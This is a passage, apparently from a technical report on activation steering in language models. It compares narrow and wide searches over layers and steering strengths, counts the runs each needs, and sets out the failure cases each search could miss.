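For the first behaviour in a new model family, it makes sense to run the wider search once and test the best settings from both the wide and narrow searches on fresh questions. Scores on the questions used for selection would favour the wider search, since the best of 107 runs is more likely to have scored well by luck. The run at layer 33 with a strength of 0.2 also shows how well the converted settings work without tuning. For later behaviours, the engineer can centre the narrow search on the large model's own best layer, because the best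 layers for Raj's seven behaviours were never more than four apart within a model. Seven behaviours would then take 221 runs instead of 749.

### Failures the narrow search would miss

The narrow search can settle on a moderately good layer when a much better one lies outside its range. Extending the range helps only if the scores are still rising at its edge, so the search would miss a separate peak at layer 65. This is most likely when the two models come from different families, but it can also happen if the developer changed the training recipe between sizes. Testing every fourth layer of the whole model would probably find such a peak and would take only 11 more runs, so it is a worthwhile precaution. The signal-to-noise ratio could give a warning with even less computation, because the engineer can calculate it for every layer while building the vectors.

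A usable strength can also fall between two tested values. Fan and colleagues found that some concepts went from too little steering to too much within a small range of strengths. If one strength has no effect and the next ruins the text, the engineer should try values between them before concluding that the layer doesn't work. The narrow search also steers only one layer at a time, so it would miss a behaviour that changes only when several layers are steered together.

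A wider search would not catch every problem either. An average can improve while many individual answers get worse, so the engineer should count how many answers moved the wrong way. Any fixed layer will also be wrong for some prompts. Searches that score only the choice between two answers can't detect problems that appear in long text, such as the answers from Llama 3.1 that never ended.
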